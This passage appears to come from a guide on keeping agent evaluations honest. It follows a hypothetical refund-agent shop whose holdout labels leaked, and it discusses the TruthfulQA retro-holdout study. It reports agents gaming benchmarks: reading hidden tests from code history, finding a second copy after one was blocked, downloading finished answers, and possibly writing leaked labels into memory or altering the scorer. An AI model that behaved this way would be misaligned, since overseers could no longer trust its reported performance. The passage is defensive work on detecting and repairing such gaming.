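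To check for tampering, the shop can rescore its stored outcomes with an untouched copy of the evaluator, much as Atinafu and Cohen scored their agents from outside the workspace. The two scores should be identical, so any difference means the original scorer was altered or faulty, though even an untouched evaluator can't detect leaked labels. If the candidate interfered with the run itself, for instance by retrying failed cases, the shop has to run the agent again, and some of the difference in scores will then be noise.

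Shao and colleagues measure what a shortcut is worth by comparing the score obtained with it to the score on the same task without it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

If the candidate solves all eight leaked cases with the folder in place and five without it, $G$ is 3/8. But this comparison works only if the candidate reads the folder during the run. If the proposer has already written the answers into the candidate's prompt or memory, removing the folder doesn't change the score. A fresh agent given only a short description of the strategy, as in the reproducer test, would not have those answers, and new cases would make them useless.

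### A rebuilt holdout for TruthfulQA

In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Haimes, Wenner and colleagues wrote new questions for TruthfulQA, a public test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. If the new questions differ from the old ones only in being unpublished, the drop in a model's score from the old set to the new one measures how much exposure inflated its original score. Haimes and colleagues called such a set a retro-holdout.

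The difficult part was showing that the two sets matched. The team rebuilt only part of the test, because the original makers had filtered the rest with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. They wrote the new questions without help from language models and then ran four tests:

- Three models trained before TruthfulQA came out had to score about the same on both sets. The differences were 1.2 to 3.3 points.
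- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly less than the 33.3% from guessing.
- A numerical measure of how similar the questions are in meaning found no significant difference.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

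Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the sets were equally hard. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference was 7 to 8 points, so harder questions could account for much of the smaller gaps. A public test can get into training data by accident, which weakens the paper's conclusion that developers will game evaluations unless someone oversees them.

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Parts of the new set have been online since January 2024, so it can't serve as a clean test of newer models. Angulo and colleagues add that even new, private questions may draw on documents in the model's training data, concern events whose outcomes are in that data, or follow a pattern found there.

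For the refund shop, 80 new cases would probably reveal a 16-point gap but would not detect the 3-point gain from eight leaked labels, because the difference in score between two sets of that size has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Repairing the refund agent

When the shop learns in round 12 that the labels have leaked, it should stop all promotions and save the code, memory, transcripts and scores from every round. It then has to find the first affected round, which is the first one where the proposer could read the labels, even if the scores rose later. If the folder appeared in round 7, the version promoted in round 9 and everything built on it are suspect, even if no transcript shows the proposer opening the folder. If the shop can't date the folder, it should assume the earliest plausible round.

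The version promoted in round 6 is the last one accepted on clean evidence, so the shop puts it back into service. It restores that version's prompts, code, tools and memory together, because notes from later rounds may contain the labels. If staff fixed a security flaw in round 8, they can reapply the fix by hand. Choosing which version to restore is much easier if every stored score has a note on whether its run was clean. Angulo and colleagues propose such a record and allow "unknown" as an entry, which is better than a guess.

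The shop also has to close the leak, and deleting the folder may not be enough. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had used a command to read a hidden test from the code's history. Luo and colleagues blocked the command, and replaying it then failed. But the environment held another copy of the test, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed that copy, new attempts by two models no longer reached the test. This is weak evidence because there were so few attempts. If one attempt in seven could still reach the test, eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time. The AI company Poolside also removed the code history from its test environments, but *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a review of samples then found deeper problems.

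A repair can also make a task impossible. Luo and colleagues blocked web access in a task where agents had downloaded a finished description of a robot instead of reconstructing it. Afterwards, only one model solved the task, in one of its three attempts, which showed that the task could still be solved legitimately.

Next, the shop retires the eight exposed cases, along with any near-copies, and can move them to the public set. It should choose which cases to retire by whether they were exposed, not by how the agent scored on them. The other 72 labels stayed hidden, so those cases can remain in the holdout, though REUSE must still count the decisions already based on them. If the shop can't tell which labels the proposer could read, it should replace all 80 cases. Faulty tests can also justify retiring a whole set. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified after finding flawed tests in 59.4%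 of the problems it audited, according to R&D World.

The eight replacements should come from unused requests of the same kind and period, with labels from staff who haven't seen the agent's answers. The shop then runs the restored version and the round 9 version on the repaired holdout, treating the second as a new candidate:

| Version | Leaked 8 | Other 72 | Old total | New 8 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
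| Round 6, restored | 6 | 50 | 56 | 5 | 55 |
| Round 9, suspect | 8 | 56 | 64 | 5 | 61 |

On the old holdout, the round 9 version had 10 wins and 2 losses, with a p-value of 0.02. On the repaired holdout it has 9 wins and 3 losses, with a p-value of 0.07, so it would no longer pass even a simple 5% rule. It may still be the better agent, since it leads by six cases, but the restored version stays in use until the shop has enough new cases to find out.
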